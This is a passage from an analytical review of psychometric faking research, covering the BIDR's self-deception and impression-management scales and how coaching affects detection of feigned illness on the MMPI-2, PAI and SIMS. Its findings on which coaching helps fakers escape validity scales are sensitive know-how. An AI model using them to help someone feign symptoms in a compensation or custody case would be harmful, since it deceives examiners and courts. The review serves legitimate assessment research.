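Paulhus recommended dichotomous scoring because only people who exaggerate can get a high score with it. Stöber and colleagues found that most researchers used continuous scoring instead, and thought there were good reasons to. Dichotomous scoring gives higher scores to people who favor the ends of a rating scale, and it misses people who flatter themselves in moderation. It also discards information, which makes the scores less reliable. In Paulhus's own manual, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a scale's items rank people, typically runs from 0.70 to 0.82 for SDE with continuous scoring and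 from 0.65 to 0.75 with dichotomous scoring. Alpha for the IM scale drops slightly less, from 0.80–0.86 to 0.75–0.80.

The self-deceptive enhancement (SDE) and impression management (IM) scales of the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR) measure different things. In the studies that Stöber and colleagues review, SDE scores correlated with Edwards's scale and IM scores with Eysenck's lie scale, while the Marlowe-Crowne scale correlated with both. Stöber and colleagues then gave 101 German students the BIDR and two newer desirability scales, and each half of the BIDR correlated with one of the newer scales but not the other. Hart and colleagues later shortened the BIDR to 16 items and still found two factors.

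Guenole and colleagues, however, report that a simple model with two correlated factors has not been the best fit for BIDR answers. In a study by Gilles Gignac, the best model for continuous scores also included a general social desirability factor across all the items and another factor for the items scored for disagreeing. So answers to the SDE and IM items partly reflect a shared tendency, and an item's wording still affects them even though Paulhus balanced the scales.

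Users of the BIDR sometimes treat the whole questionnaire as a test of lying. The publisher of the commercial seventh version also calls it the Paulhus Deception Scales, according to UBC's *The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*. Someone who knew only that name might accuse a high scorer on SDE of lying, although in Paulhus's theory that person believes every answer.

### From two types to four

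In 1991 Paulhus and Douglas Reid found that some self-deception items reflected enhancement, or overconfidence in one's own good qualities, while others reflected denial, or a refusal to admit bad ones. UBC's page gives a separate 20-item scale for self-deceptive denial. Agreeing with "I have never felt joy over someone else's failure" raises the score, as does disagreeing with "I must admit that revenge can be sweet".

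This finding was awkward for the theory in two ways. First, the distinction between claiming virtues and denying faults, which Paulhus had rejected as the main division in 1984, had reappeared within self-deception. Second, denial correlated highly with impression management. If one scale measured sincere mistakes and the other deliberate lies, there was no obvious reason for the same people to score high on both, though both scales are about being morally good.

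In 2002 Paulhus revised the model to distinguish two kinds of flattering content, each of which people might believe or might put on for an audience. Some people present themselves as superheroes, who are clever, fearless and emotionally stable. Others present themselves as saints, who are dutiful, agreeable and free of bad impulses. He linked the superhero to a need for power and the saint to a need for approval.

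| | Superhero (competence and status) | Saint (morality and restraint) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent believes it | Self-deceptive enhancement | Self-deceptive denial |
| Respondent knows better | Agency management | Communion management |

The original scales differ in subject as well as awareness. In the table, SDE is in the top left, and the old IM scale, with its items about eavesdropping and speeding, is mostly in the bottom right. So a difference between them might be due to either subject or awareness. To isolate awareness, a researcher has to compare two scales in the same column.

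Paulhus wrote a new questionnaire, the Comprehensive Inventory of Desirable Responding, with 20 items for each of the four types. Dodaj gave it to 200 students in Mostar, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. When they answered anonymously with instructions to be honest, the scales grouped by subject:

| Pair of scales | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-deceptive enhancement and agency management | Superhero content | 0.53 |
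| Self-deceptive denial and communion management | Saint content | 0.63 |
| Agency management and communion management | Supposedly deliberate | 0.04 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement and self-deceptive denial | Supposedly sincere | 0.18 |

Students who made "deliberate" claims to be saints also tended to make "sincere" ones, but their "deliberate" claims to be superheroes showed no such link. People who deceive themselves about their morals may also lie about them, even on an anonymous form. A simpler explanation is that the two saint scales measure much the same thing. When Dodaj told the students to pose as job applicants, their scores on the self-deception scales rose too, as in similar experiments. She concluded that the questionnaire was not a valid measure of Paulhus's model, but did not think this proved the model wrong.

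Comparisons between cultures raise the same difficulty. *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity* (Bou Malham and Saucier, 2016) cites research in which people from collectivist cultures scored higher on impression management and lower on self-deceptive enhancement than people from individualist ones. This would mean that collectivists lie more and deceive themselves less if the scales measure awareness, or that they care more about being good and less about being impressive if the scales measure subject matter. The second reading is more natural, although some cultures that emphasise saving face may also encourage people to knowingly give the desirable answer.

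Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* states that the confounding of style and content in these measures "has yet to be solved". The lab has turned to a more objective method that does not depend on people's descriptions of their own character.

### From an audience effect to an intention

The remaining support for reading IM scores as deliberate is the comparison of anonymous and public answers. Paulhus's inference from it can be set out in steps:

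1. People score higher on the IM scale when others can see their answers.
2. The audience affects the answers only by giving people a reason to look good.
3. People's beliefs about themselves do not change with the audience.
4. Therefore the extra points come from claims that people do not believe.
5. Therefore a high IM score is a sign of faking, and a high score on a scale that an audience does not affect is a sign of self-deception.

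The first premise has a fair amount of support. Besides Paulhus's 1984 study, later work reviewed by Stöber and colleagues found substantially higher IM scores in public, while SDE scores hardly changed. But one study they describe, by Booth-Kewley and colleagues in 1992, found an effect of anonymity only with continuous scoring. With the dichotomous scoring that Paulhus recommends, scores on neither scale changed, perhaps because an audience often shifts people's answers only a little. Someone who moves from 3 to 5 on every item gains 40 points in continuous scoring and none in dichotomous scoring.

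The second premise could fail if people take less care over anonymous forms. Someone who answers at random has a two-in-seven chance of scoring on each item, and so averages 5.7 out of 20 under dichotomous scoring. If careful respondents average 8 with or without an audience, and a fifth of the anonymous group answers at random, that group averages about 7.5. The public group then scores half a point higher even though nobody has lied. Researchers can guard against this by checking for careless answers with a consistency scale such as VRIN.

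The inference depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a headteacher fills in the BIDR anonymously at home. When he reads the item about speeding, he remembers driving too fast to catch a train, and he agrees with it. A month later he fills it in for the school's governors, with his name at the top. Now he thinks of himself as a headteacher and remembers the road safety lessons he has taught, but not the drive to the train, so he disagrees with the item. He believes both answers as he gives them, but his IM score is higher when he has an audience, so we would wrongly infer that he is faking.

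Bou Malham and Saucier give some reason to think such people exist. They suggest that a person who claims perfect conduct may be describing the person he thinks he ought to be. Someone who answers "Of course not" to "Are you a dishonest person?" may mean that he knows dishonesty is wrong and tries to avoid it. They also describe a theory that people answer questionnaires in line with their reputations, so that someone known for being forgiving agrees that she has never hated anyone, though this is literally false. Neither idea shows how often people believe such answers while giving them, but both explain how an audience could change an answer without making it a lie.

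A defender of Paulhus could reply that this is rare, and that most people who stop admitting to speeding when their name is on the form know what they are doing. That is probably true. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 raise their scores by lying and 10 do so in the headteacher's way. Then 75% of the people whose scores rose are fakers, and the audience effect is decent evidence of lying in the group. But these numbers are invented, and replacing them with real ones would require independent evidence of what each person believed, which the comparison of public and anonymous scores does not provide.

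The last step also assumes that liars tell the truth when nobody can identify them, but a habitual liar may not. For example, a woman who has told people for years that she never gossips, knowing it is false, may write the same thing on an anonymous form, out of habit or because she doubts that the form is anonymous. Her score would be the same with or without an audience, so she would count as a self-deceiver. If many people lied this way on a scale's items, its average would barely change between public and anonymous conditions, and researchers would conclude that it measured sincere beliefs.

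| Person | Anonymous score | Public score | Verdict of the audience test | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faker | Low | High | Faking | Faking |
| Stable self-flatterer | High | High | Self-deception | Self-deception |
| Headteacher | Low | High | Faking | Sincere |
| Habitual liar | High | High | Self-deception | Faking |

Scores on a scale may also stay the same because the audience does not value the traits its items describe. UBC's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives "I am a completely rational person" as a sample SDE item. A student who wants to impress a psychologist may think that agreeing would look arrogant, but he would have more reason to agree if he were applying to be a trader. Bou Malham and Saucier cite studies in which people raised their SDE scores when told to present themselves as self-confident, so stable SDE scores with one audience do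 not show that people believe their answers.

Even if all of this were settled for groups, an individual's score would still be hard to interpret. Suppose students average 6 points on IM anonymously and 8 in public. The 6 points they score without an audience could come from real virtue, flattering self-images or habitual lies. A student who scores 15 in public might have gained 10 of those points because of the audience, or none. To find out, a researcher would also need an anonymous form from that student. She could match the two forms only by secretly breaking the promise of anonymity or by using a code that the student trusted. An employer has only the form with the applicant's name on it.

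## Experiments in which people are told to fake

A headteacher who denies speeding on a signed form may believe his denial, so comparing public and anonymous answers cannot show who is lying. A simulation study avoids this problem because the researcher tells some of the volunteers to fake. In the simplest version, the volunteers know nothing about validity scales.

### How many naive fakers the MMPI scales flag

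Several meta-analyses have averaged the results of these studies on the MMPI. For people told to hide psychological problems, Baer, Wetter and Berry (1992) found that fakers and honest respondents differed by an average d of 1.05 on the original MMPI's under-reporting scales. Baer and Miller (2002) found 1.25 for the MMPI-2. Over-reporting (presenting oneself as sicker than one is) produces much larger differences. Berry, Baer and Harris (1991) found an average of about 2 for the original MMPI, and Rogers, Sewell and colleagues (2003) found about the same for Fp, the MMPI-2 scale of answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients.

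The last two columns below are calculated from these effect sizes, assuming bell curves of equal width and a cut score that 90% of honest respondents pass.

| What volunteers faked | d | Fakers flagged | Flag is right if 10% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good health, MMPI | 1.05 | 41% | 31% |
| Good health, MMPI-2 | 1.25 | 49% | 35% |
| Illness, either version | about 2 | 76% | 46% |

A parent in a custody dispute who hides her depression has about a 50% chance of going undetected on the MMPI-2 without any preparation, while a claimant who invents an illness has about a 25% chance.

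Illness is probably harder to fake than health because a claimant faking illness has to guess which symptoms real patients report, while a parent faking health only has to answer as healthy people do. She can deny every symptom of depression but admit that she sometimes wants to swear, and her score on the L scale will stay low.

### Whether self-deception scores stay still

Paulhus's theory predicts that an instruction to fake will raise a student's IM score on the BIDR but not his SDE score. The instruction changes what he writes on the form but not what he believes about himself, so it should not affect his answers to the SDE items if they record sincere overconfidence.

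Paulhus, Bruce and Trapnell tested this in 1995 by randomly assigning 370 undergraduates to seven groups, each given a different instruction. The table shows the average IM scores, out of 20, as Vispoel, Kilinc and Schneider (2023) report them in *Detecting Faking on Self-Report Measures Using the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*.

| Instruction | Students | Average IM score |
|---|---|---|
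| Respond honestly | 132 | 5.3 |
| Fake the best candidate | 48 | 14.1 |
| Fake good without arousing suspicion | 44 | 12.0 |
| Play up your good points | 49 | 10.8 |
| Be somewhat modest | 17 | 5.1 |
| Fake bad without arousing suspicion | 37 | 2.5 |
| Fake the worst possible candidate | 43 | 1.1 |

IM scores followed the instructions closely, and the groups did not differ reliably on SDE. This is what the theory predicts. (Accounts of the experiment conflict on one detail. Stöber and colleagues report that students faking the worst candidate scored significantly higher on SDE than honest students.)

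The scoring may have contributed to this result, though. The students answered on a five-point scale. Under Paulhus's rules for that format, as set out by Stöber and colleagues, an IM item earns a point for a 4 or a 5, but an SDE item earns one only for a 5. A faker who moves from 3 to 4 on every item therefore gains 20 points on IM and none on SDE.

Stöber and colleagues used the seven-point format, which has the same threshold for both scales. They recruited 55 students in Duisburg, Germany, some of them adults at a night school. Everyone first answered normally, and then 28 of them answered again, trying to make as good an impression as possible. Their IM scores rose by 31 points on the 20-to-140 scale, and their SDE scores rose by 14, about half as much. Both increases were highly significant.

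In the much larger experiment by Vispoel and colleagues, SDE moved nearly as far as IM. They gave the BIDR to 448 college students, first telling them to be honest and then telling them to fake. Half imagined applying for a job they badly wanted, and the other half having to apply for a job they did not want at all. In the first group, average scores rose from 80 to 120 on IM (d = 1.69) and from 82 to 113 on SDE (d = 1.53).

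Vispoel and colleagues then looked for the cut scores that best separated faked records from honest ones. For each kind of faking, they mixed 224 faked records with honest records from the 224 students in the other half. The best scoring methods sorted 85 to 93% of the records correctly, depending on the scale and the kind of faking.

These percentages don't show directly how many fakers got through, because the published error rates are shares of all 448 records. On the IM scale, the missed fakers are 10.7% of all records but 21% of the fakers. The results for faking good, converted into numbers of people, are as follows.

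| Scale (continuous scoring) | Fakers flagged, of 224 | Honest students flagged, of 224 | Flag is right if 10% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 176 | 6 | 77% |
| SDE | 177 | 19 | 51% |

IM, the scale meant to detect lying, identified one fewer liar than the scale that lying is not supposed to affect. IM is still the better test because it misclassified far fewer honest students as liars. Both scales look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose the cut scores using the same records they then sorted.

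Only six of the 224 honest students scored like fakers on IM, which is mildly encouraging. Some of the 224 must have had flattering views of themselves, so sincere self-flattery may seldom raise IM scores as far as an all-out lie does. But the students were taking part for course credit and had nothing to gain from making a good impression, whereas the headteacher's sincere denial came from having an audience that mattered to him.

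When told to make a bad impression, the Duisburg students raised their SDE scores, while the American students lowered theirs. The Duisburg rise was 4.6 points out of 20 with dichotomous scoring, which counts only extreme answers. Stöber and colleagues suggest that these students thought a person who claims total control of himself makes a bad impression. The American students' average fell from 82 to 57 with continuous scoring. Apparently the Duisburg students imitated someone boastful and the American students someone incompetent. We can't learn much from either group's answers about what its members sincerely believed about themselves.

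### Why the results differ

In the 1995 experiment, 48 students faked being the best candidate and 132 answered honestly. With groups of that size, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed a shift in SDE as large as the one in 2023, so the small groups do not explain why SDE did not shift. One likely reason is the scoring rule for the five-point format. Another is that students in the two later experiments had practice, because they answered every item honestly before they faked. Vispoel and colleagues chose this order to help them fake successfully. In 1995 each student answered under only one instruction.

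Which scale people inflate also depends on the virtues they think their audience wants, as Pauls and Crost (2004) found in *Effects of faking on self-deception and impression management scales*. They gave the BIDR to 155 people under ordinary instructions and under three kinds of instruction to look good: a general one, one that called for agency (competence and status) and one that called for communion (warmth and morality). The participants also rated how desirable 190 personality words were, and rated those related to impression management (IM) higher than those related to self-deceptive enhancement (SDE). People who simply want to look good will therefore tend to claim honesty before brilliance. With suitable instructions, however, people faked SDE too.

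Galić, Jerneić and Parmač found the same pattern in *About saints and superheroes*. They used Paulhus's later questionnaire, which has separate "sincere" and "deliberate" scales for claims to be a superhero and for claims to be a saint. They compared 224 people answering honestly with 249 faking agency and 196 faking communion. Superhero scores rose most in the agency group, and saint scores rose most in the communion group. In both cases, the supposedly sincere scales rose along with the deliberate ones.

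The SDE score therefore stays still only when fakers see no advantage in raising it, or when the scoring does not register the change.

### One scale with two meanings

A defender of Paulhus could accept all this and make a weaker claim, that SDE measures sincere self-flattery as long as people answer honestly. On this view, the scale can be valid for honest respondents even though faking changes its scores.

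This weaker claim has some support. Parmač Kovačić, Galić and Jerneić (2014), in *Social Desirability Scales as Indicators of Self-Enhancement and Impression Management*, wrote two scales, one for superhero claims and one for saint claims. They intended both to measure self-enhancement (an inflated view of oneself) when people answer honestly and impression management when people are under pressure to look good, and did not label either scale as sincere or deliberate.

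A second study compared the scores with indicators of self-enhancement and impression management from outside the scales. Both scales correlated most strongly with the indicators of self-enhancement when people answered honestly, but more strongly with those of impression management when people were under pressure to present themselves well.

The same items can therefore reflect a flattering self-image in one situation and deliberate faking in another. This is better evidence than a rise in scores, because it links the scores to something other than the questionnaire. It also suggests that Paulhus was right that the two processes exist but wrong that each could be measured with its own items.

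The result helps researchers interpret the scores of a whole group. In an anonymous survey where nobody gains by lying, a researcher can reasonably read high scores as self-flattery. The result is much less help with an individual job applicant, because some applicants under pressure still answer honestly, and some of those have a flattering view of themselves. To interpret an applicant's high score, a psychologist would need to know already whether he gave in to the pressure, which is what she was using the scale to find out. In *Usefulness of item response latencies in separating self-enhancement from impression management*, Parmač Kovačić has since tried using how long people take to answer each item.

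### Measurement invariance

Psychologists can test whether a scale works the same way when people lie by checking it for measurement invariance. A scale has this property across two conditions if its items relate to the underlying factor in the same way in both. Guenole and colleagues compare a scale without it to a ruler that works differently on short and long distances.

In the usual model, the answer expected from a person depends on two properties of the item:

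expected answer = intercept + loading × person's level on the factor

The intercept is the answer expected from someone at the average level of the factor, and the loading is how much that answer rises with each unit of the factor. Suppose an IM item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5. A person one unit above average on impression management should then answer 3.5. If the item is invariant, this holds whether she answers honestly or fakes, so any rise in her answer comes from a rise in her impression management. But if the intercept drops to 2.5 when people fake, an answer of 3 indicates an average level in an honest person and a level one unit higher in a faker, so the psychologist cannot compare their answers.

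Guenole and colleagues found only one earlier test of invariance that covered the whole BIDR. Its conclusion was hard to interpret because it treated two sets of answers from the same people as if they came from independent groups. For their own test, they asked 516 people to complete the BIDR twice, once honestly and once as if trying to get a job they really wanted. For each of the 40 items in turn, they forced the loading and intercept to be equal in the two conditions and checked whether the model then fitted the answers significantly worse. The fit was not significantly worse for 34 of the items.

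One of the six exceptions was "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught", a longer version of the statement that the five people ticked earlier. People agreed with it far more when they were faking, but less than their other answers predicted. Guenole and colleagues suspect that fakers see little need to claim a perfect record when they can hide their offences. Another exception, "I don't care to know what other people really think of me", was a good indicator of SDE when people were honest but was almost unrelated to it when they faked.

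With these six items allowed to vary, SDE rose by 1.16 standard deviations under faking and IM by 1.32. The scores in the faking condition had two peaks, however, as if some people had ignored the instruction. Guenole and colleagues therefore fitted a second model with two groups, one that followed the instruction and one that answered as before. The model put about 31% of people in the group that answered as before. Among the others, SDE rose by 2.24 standard deviations and IM by 2.34. (Some of the 31% may have followed the instruction. A person whose honest answers were already very flattering would have had little to change.)

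Guenole and colleagues conclude that the BIDR can measure how much people fake if scorers add up the full answers instead of counting only the extreme ones. Some of the usual measures of fit for the model behind this conclusion were adequate, but others fell short of the conventional standard. They also advise against using the BIDR to correct people's trait scores, partly because people who score high when faking also tend slightly to score high when honest.

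If the SDE items measure the same thing when people answer honestly and when they fake, the theory of self-deception has a problem. Scores rise by more than two standard deviations when researchers tell people to fake, but that instruction cannot make people sincerely believe that their judgement is excellent, so the items cannot be measuring only sincere belief. If the items instead change their meaning when people fake, SDE could still measure self-deception in honest people. But a psychologist could not compare honest scores with faked ones, or interpret a high score without knowing which kind it was.

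Other results suggest that faking changes what the scales measure. Vispoel and colleagues compared a model in which all 40 items measure one factor with a model that separates IM from SDE, using a fit index on which 1 is perfect and 0.90 is acceptable. With continuous scoring, the one-factor model scored 0.69 on honest answers and the two-factor model 0.75, so neither fitted well, but separating the scales helped a little. On answers from students faking good, the models scored 0.96 and 0.97, so separating the scales added almost nothing. The researchers think that faking replaces the original constructs with a single tendency that affects both scales.

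SDE and IM also merge in the model of Guenole and colleagues. Among people who followed the instruction to fake, the correlation between the two scales was 0.27 when they answered honestly and 0.79 when they faked. Their honest and faked scores correlated at only 0.14 on SDE and 0.20 on IM. Pauls and Crost found no relation between honest and faked scores, and concluded that both scales lose their original meaning when people fake.

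The two sets of findings are compatible, because each item can stay connected to its own scale even as the two scales come to rank people in nearly the same order. Among honest people, how clever they say they are is only loosely related to how good they say they are. Fakers differ mostly in how thoroughly they fake, and a thorough faker raises both scores. A person who scores very high on both scales is therefore more suspect than one who scores high on SDE alone, but someone who sincerely thinks she is very clever and very good would get the same scores.

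### Kroger's objection

In *Invalidity of Validity Scales* (1975), Kroger and Turnbull criticised this kind of experiment because bluntly telling people to fake almost guarantees that they will be detected. A student told to "fake bad" on the MMPI has no particular illness in mind and nobody to convince, so he has no reason to hold back and reports many symptoms, which is what the infrequency scales measure. A real claimant wants an examiner to believe a particular story, for example about a car accident and the nightmares that followed, so she has reason not to claim that she hears voices or that people are plotting against her. If they are right, simulation studies overestimate how often the scales detect the people psychologists most want to catch.

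The 1995 experiment offers a partial test of Kroger and Turnbull's claim that blunt instructions inflate the scores, because its instructions varied in bluntness. Students told to fake the best candidate scored 8.8 points higher on IM than honest students. The difference was 6.7 points for those told to fake good without arousing suspicion, and 5.5 points for those told only to play up their good points. The subtler instructions thus reduced the difference by about 24% and 38%. Kroger and Turnbull were right that bluntness inflates the scores, but most of the effect remained under the subtler instructions.

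That reply works better for group averages than for individuals, because a psychologist has to choose a cutoff score. A cutoff of 13 would flag the average student who faked being the best candidate but clear the average student who tried not to arouse suspicion. The MMPI has the same weakness. *Evading Detection on the MMPI-2* gave graduate students a realistic predicament and an incentive to malinger. Cautioning them not to exaggerate made them significantly better at avoiding detection.

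Defenders of simulation studies also reply that volunteers may be worse fakers than people with something at stake. A student who earns the same course credit whatever he does may not bother to fake, and this makes the scales look less accurate than they are. The 31% who seemed to ignore the instruction are an example. Vispoel and colleagues similarly argue that most of the 48 students faking good whom the IM scale missed had understood the instructions but could not fake effectively. The 48 averaged 88, close to the honest average of 80, while the fakers whom the scale caught averaged 128.

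This argument is partly circular. The students answered only the BIDR, so the only sign that they had faked badly was that their BIDR scores had barely risen. A skilled applicant would get the same result, an IM score of about 88, by raising her answers about diligence and teamwork but admitting that she sometimes drives too fast. To tell her from a student who did not try, a researcher would also have to give the volunteers a trait questionnaire and see whether their scores on it rose.

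## Experiments in which fakers are coached

A volunteer whose score barely rises may be lazy, or may be faking well. The volunteers described so far had to work out for themselves how to fake, but people with something at stake can get help. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* cites a survey in which 48% of American lawyers thought they should give clients information about psychological tests, and adds that lawyers in brain injury cases do so regularly. Other people look the tests up. Boskovic, Akca and Giromini (2022), in *Symptom coaching and symptom validity tests*, cite research in which 8 to 26% of the websites that the researchers visited threatened the validity of tests for feigning. (Pages like these are probably in the training data of language models too.)

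Psychologists distinguish two kinds of coaching. Symptom coaching gives people facts about the disorder they are to feign, for example that people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) often have nightmares. Detection coaching warns them that the questionnaire contains validity scales and sometimes explains how the scales work. A claimant could have either kind of knowledge without the other.

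### The meta-analysis of 99 studies

In 2021 Maria Aparcero and three colleagues pooled 99 studies of feigning on the MMPI-2, with 19,536 participants. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises their results. Each study compared honest respondents, either healthy or ill, with people who feigned or exaggerated symptoms, with or without coaching.

Coaching fakers on symptoms did not make them harder to detect, but coaching them on how to avoid detection did. Detection coaching reduced the effect size of F (answers rare in the general population) by about 40% and that of Fp (answers rare even among psychiatric patients) by about 10%.

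Aparcero and colleagues report g, a version of d adjusted for small samples. In the table below, the uncoached values are calculated back from those percentages. The last two columns assume, as before, bell curves of equal width and a cut score that 90% of honest respondents pass.

| Scale | g, uncoached | g after detection coaching | Uncoached fakers flagged | Coached fakers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
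| F | about 2.0 | 1.19 | 76% | 46% |
| Fp | about 1.4 | 1.29 | 56% | 50% |

Across all the over-reporting scales in the analysis, g for coached fakers ranged from 0.89 to 1.95. Aparcero and colleagues call these effects moderate to very large and find them reassuring. The differences between groups are large, but at the same 90% specificity they correspond to catching between 35% and 75% of coached fakers, so coached people can go undetected on the MMPI-2 fairly often. Palo Alto University quotes more cautious advice from the paper, that clinicians who suspect feigning should expect smaller elevations from coached people and should also weigh interviews and information from people who know the client.

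The averages also depend on who the honest respondents were. Rogers, Sewell and colleagues (2003), in *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders*, analysed MMPI-2 studies separately by comparison group. On the F scale, the difference between fakers and healthy people was d = 4.05, but between fakers and real patients it was 2.21. Comparing fakers with patients instead of healthy volunteers reduced the effect by about 1.8, more than twice the 0.8 reduction from detection coaching. Clinicians have to tell fakers from patients, so they may find both coached fakers and genuinely ill clients hard to classify.

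*Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory* (Hawes and Boccaccini, 2009) reports a similar analysis of the PAI. Uncoached fakers scored higher than honest respondents by a d of 1.48 on the Negative Impression scale, 1.13 on the Rogers discriminant function and 1.15 on the Malingering Index, which counts suspicious features of the whole profile. Hawes and Boccaccini conclude that all three over-reporting measures also strongly predicted coached malingering. But a d of 1.15 means catching about 45% of fakers at 90% specificity, so the Malingering Index catches about as many uncoached fakers as F catches coached ones.

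### Five kinds of preparation for one test

A meta-analysis combines studies that gave different instructions to different people, so comparing kinds of coaching directly requires one experiment that gives them to similar people. *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2022) did this with the SIMS, the 75-item malingering questionnaire.

All the fakers were students who were asked to imagine the same story. A traffic accident had left them anxious and depressed. Their symptoms had mostly passed while the compensation case dragged on, but they felt entitled to the money and decided to pretend they were still ill. One group got only this story. Each of the other groups also got either a description of anxiety and depression, a warning that an expert might notice if they overdid it, both of these, or a detailed briefing on how tests for feigning work.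 The students had to answer every comprehension question correctly before they could take part, and they earned extra course credit only if they completed the questionnaires in their role.

The comparison group was 58 outpatients being treated for anxiety and depression after real traffic accidents. They had already settled their compensation claims, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The table uses the two usual cutoffs, above 14 and above 16.

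| Group | Average SIMS score (SD) | d against patients | Flagged, cutoff 14 | Flagged, cutoff 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story only (45) | 22.0 (10.9) | 1.62 | 89% | 78% |
| Symptoms (45) | 18.6 (2.8) | 2.87 | 98% | 89% |
| Warning (44) | 19.0 (8.2) | 1.60 | 82% | 59% |
| Symptoms and warning (45) | 19.7 (8.1) | 1.72 | 80% | 69% |
| Detailed briefing (45) | 16.6 (4.1) | 1.95 | 78% | 58% |
| Patients (58) | 8.7 (4.0) | – | 17% | 10% |

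As in the meta-analysis, facts about the disorder did not help fakers avoid detection. The SIMS caught 44 of the 45 students who had read about the symptoms and 40 of the 45 who knew only the story. Puente-López and colleagues suggest that the description may draw people's attention to the items that match it without making them exaggerate any less.

The warning did help, and at the higher cutoff it helped as much as the detailed briefing. The SIMS flagged 26 people in each of those two groups. This suggests that fakers mainly need to know that someone is checking, although with groups of about 45 the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

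The d column is misleading here. The briefed students have a higher d than the students who knew only the story, yet the SIMS caught far fewer of them. This can happen because d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The students who knew only the story scored from 9 to 67, and this wide spread makes d small even though most of them were well above the cutoff of 16. The briefed students' scores clustered around 16.6, which makes d large, but that is so close to the cutoff that 19 of the 45 went undetected.

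For a d of 1.95 and a specificity of 90%, the bell-curve method predicts that a test will catch 75% of fakers, but the SIMS caught 58% of the briefed students at nearly the same specificity. The calculated percentages for F and Fp may therefore also be too high, if coached fakers on the MMPI-2 also aim for scores just below the suspicious range.

A psychologist who suspects coaching can still take a high SIMS score seriously but should put less trust in a low one. Suppose half the people taking the test are faking and the cutoff is 16. If the fakers know only the story, 88% of the people flagged are faking, and so are 20% of those not flagged. If the fakers have had the detailed briefing, those figures are 85% and 32%.

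She could also lower the cutoff to 14, as Puente-López and colleagues suggest. In their data this would catch 35 of the briefed students instead of 26, but it would wrongly flag ten of the 58 patients instead of six. It would clear only 83% of patients, short of the 90% that experts recommend.

The volunteers also filled in questionnaires about their symptoms. On the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, the real patients averaged 20.9 and the unprepared fakers 23.7. The briefed fakers, who had lower scores on the validity test, averaged only 6.9, about a third of the patients' average, even though they were supposed to convince an examiner that they were still seriously ill. But their answers about pain, energy and social life did not differ significantly from the patients'. A claimant who answered as they did might pass the validity test and still fail to prove that she was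 depressed.

Other experiments on the SIMS give very different figures. Puente-López and colleagues cite three by Marko Jelicic and others in which the SIMS caught 80, 86 and 90% of coached fakers. Two of these were about feigned psychosis. Boskovic and colleagues cite one in which students feigned depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, after reading about the disorder and receiving a warning. The SIMS caught between 36 and 52% of them, depending on the cutoff, and flagged no honest students. The disorder being feigned may explain some of the difference, because many SIMS items describe bizarre complaints, which fit most people's idea of psychosis much better than their idea of depression.

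Boskovic and colleagues also ran their own experiment on whether the internet helps people fake. They randomly gave 193 students one of three tests for feigning, the SIMS or one of two newer questionnaires. About two-thirds of the students pretended to be depressed, after reading about the symptoms and a warning "not to overdo it". Some of them also got links to two websites about depression. Fakers with the links scored slightly lower than those without on all three tests, but the difference was not significant, and the tests still detected most of the fakers.

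This is weak evidence that online research is harmless, since each faking group had only 16 to 25 members. Every faker had also received the warning and a description of the symptoms, so the experiment can show only what the links added to coaching, not the effect of the coaching itself.

### Which illness people feign

*Does The Disorder Matter?* (2013) reports an experiment in which 265 undergraduates were asked to feign schizophrenia, PTSD or generalised anxiety disorder on the MMPI-2 and the PAI. Half of the groups were coached on both the disorder and the validity scales. On several scales of both tests, the effect of coaching depended on which disorder the students were feigning. Because the coached students received both kinds of information, the experiment does not show which kind mattered for which disorder.

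Some disorders are easier to feign than others, probably partly because people are more familiar with them. In *Detecting Feigned Depression and Schizophrenia on the MMPI-2*, the validity scales detected feigned schizophrenia better than feigned depression, which the researchers thought was probably because people know more about depression from their own lives. Someone who has been miserable for a month has a rough idea of what depression is like, while few students have heard voices. In the studies that Rogers and colleagues pooled, people feigning schizophrenia differed from patients with schizophrenia by a d of 3.00 on the F scale, compared with 1.18 for PTSD.

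A difference of this size means some fakers have little to gain from coaching. If a scale already misses most people who feign PTSD, telling them about the scale cannot make them much harder to catch.

This may help explain a result on the MMPI-3, the newest edition, that seems to contradict the meta-analysis. In that experiment, 304 people imagined seeking compensation after an accident and feigned either PTSD or major depression. About half of them also received information about the symptoms and the validity scales. All the faking groups scored higher than real patients on every over-reporting scale, but coaching made no apparent difference. With about 150 people in each condition, the experiment was almost certainly large enough to detect a loss as large as the one found for F in the meta-analysis.

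Either the information was too limited to help, or coaching affects the MMPI-3 scales less than it affects F, or the uncoached fakers already faked about as well as the coached ones. The experiment also found that cutoffs lower than those in the test manual might detect fakers best, so the manual's cutoffs probably miss too many fakers, coached or not.

### Whether rare symptoms hold up better

Fp kept about 90% of its effect size after detection coaching and F kept about 60%, which suggests that psychologists should build scales from answers that are rare among patients. Fp probably held up better because a warned faker holds back from answers that seem too extreme to her. Many F items sound plainly abnormal, so she can recognise and avoid them. To avoid the Fp items, she would have to know which abnormal-sounding complaints real patients seldom make, and a warning does not include that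 information.

Coaching with a page of PTSD symptoms may help fakers so little because the page lists what patients usually report and omits the hundreds of complaints they rarely report. The studies did not test this explanation directly. Extensive knowledge may help more. In one experiment on the MMPI-2-RF, simulators with a sophisticated knowledge of symptoms were less likely than naive ones to be caught, though the over-reporting scales still identified most of them. The test's version of Fp separated simulators from patients best, whatever the simulators' level of knowledge.

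Fp's advantage is smaller than the percentages suggest. F started out ahead, so the two scales are nearly level after coaching, at 1.19 for F and 1.29 for Fp. The average difference between coached fakers and honest people therefore gives little reason to prefer either scale.

The stronger case for Fp comes from the scores of people who really are ill. Rogers and colleagues calculated average T scores for presumably genuine patients and for feigners.

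| Group | F | Fp |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with PTSD | 86 | 69 |
| Patients with schizophrenia | 80 | 67 |
| All genuine patients | 66 | 60 |
| All feigners | 108 | 86 |

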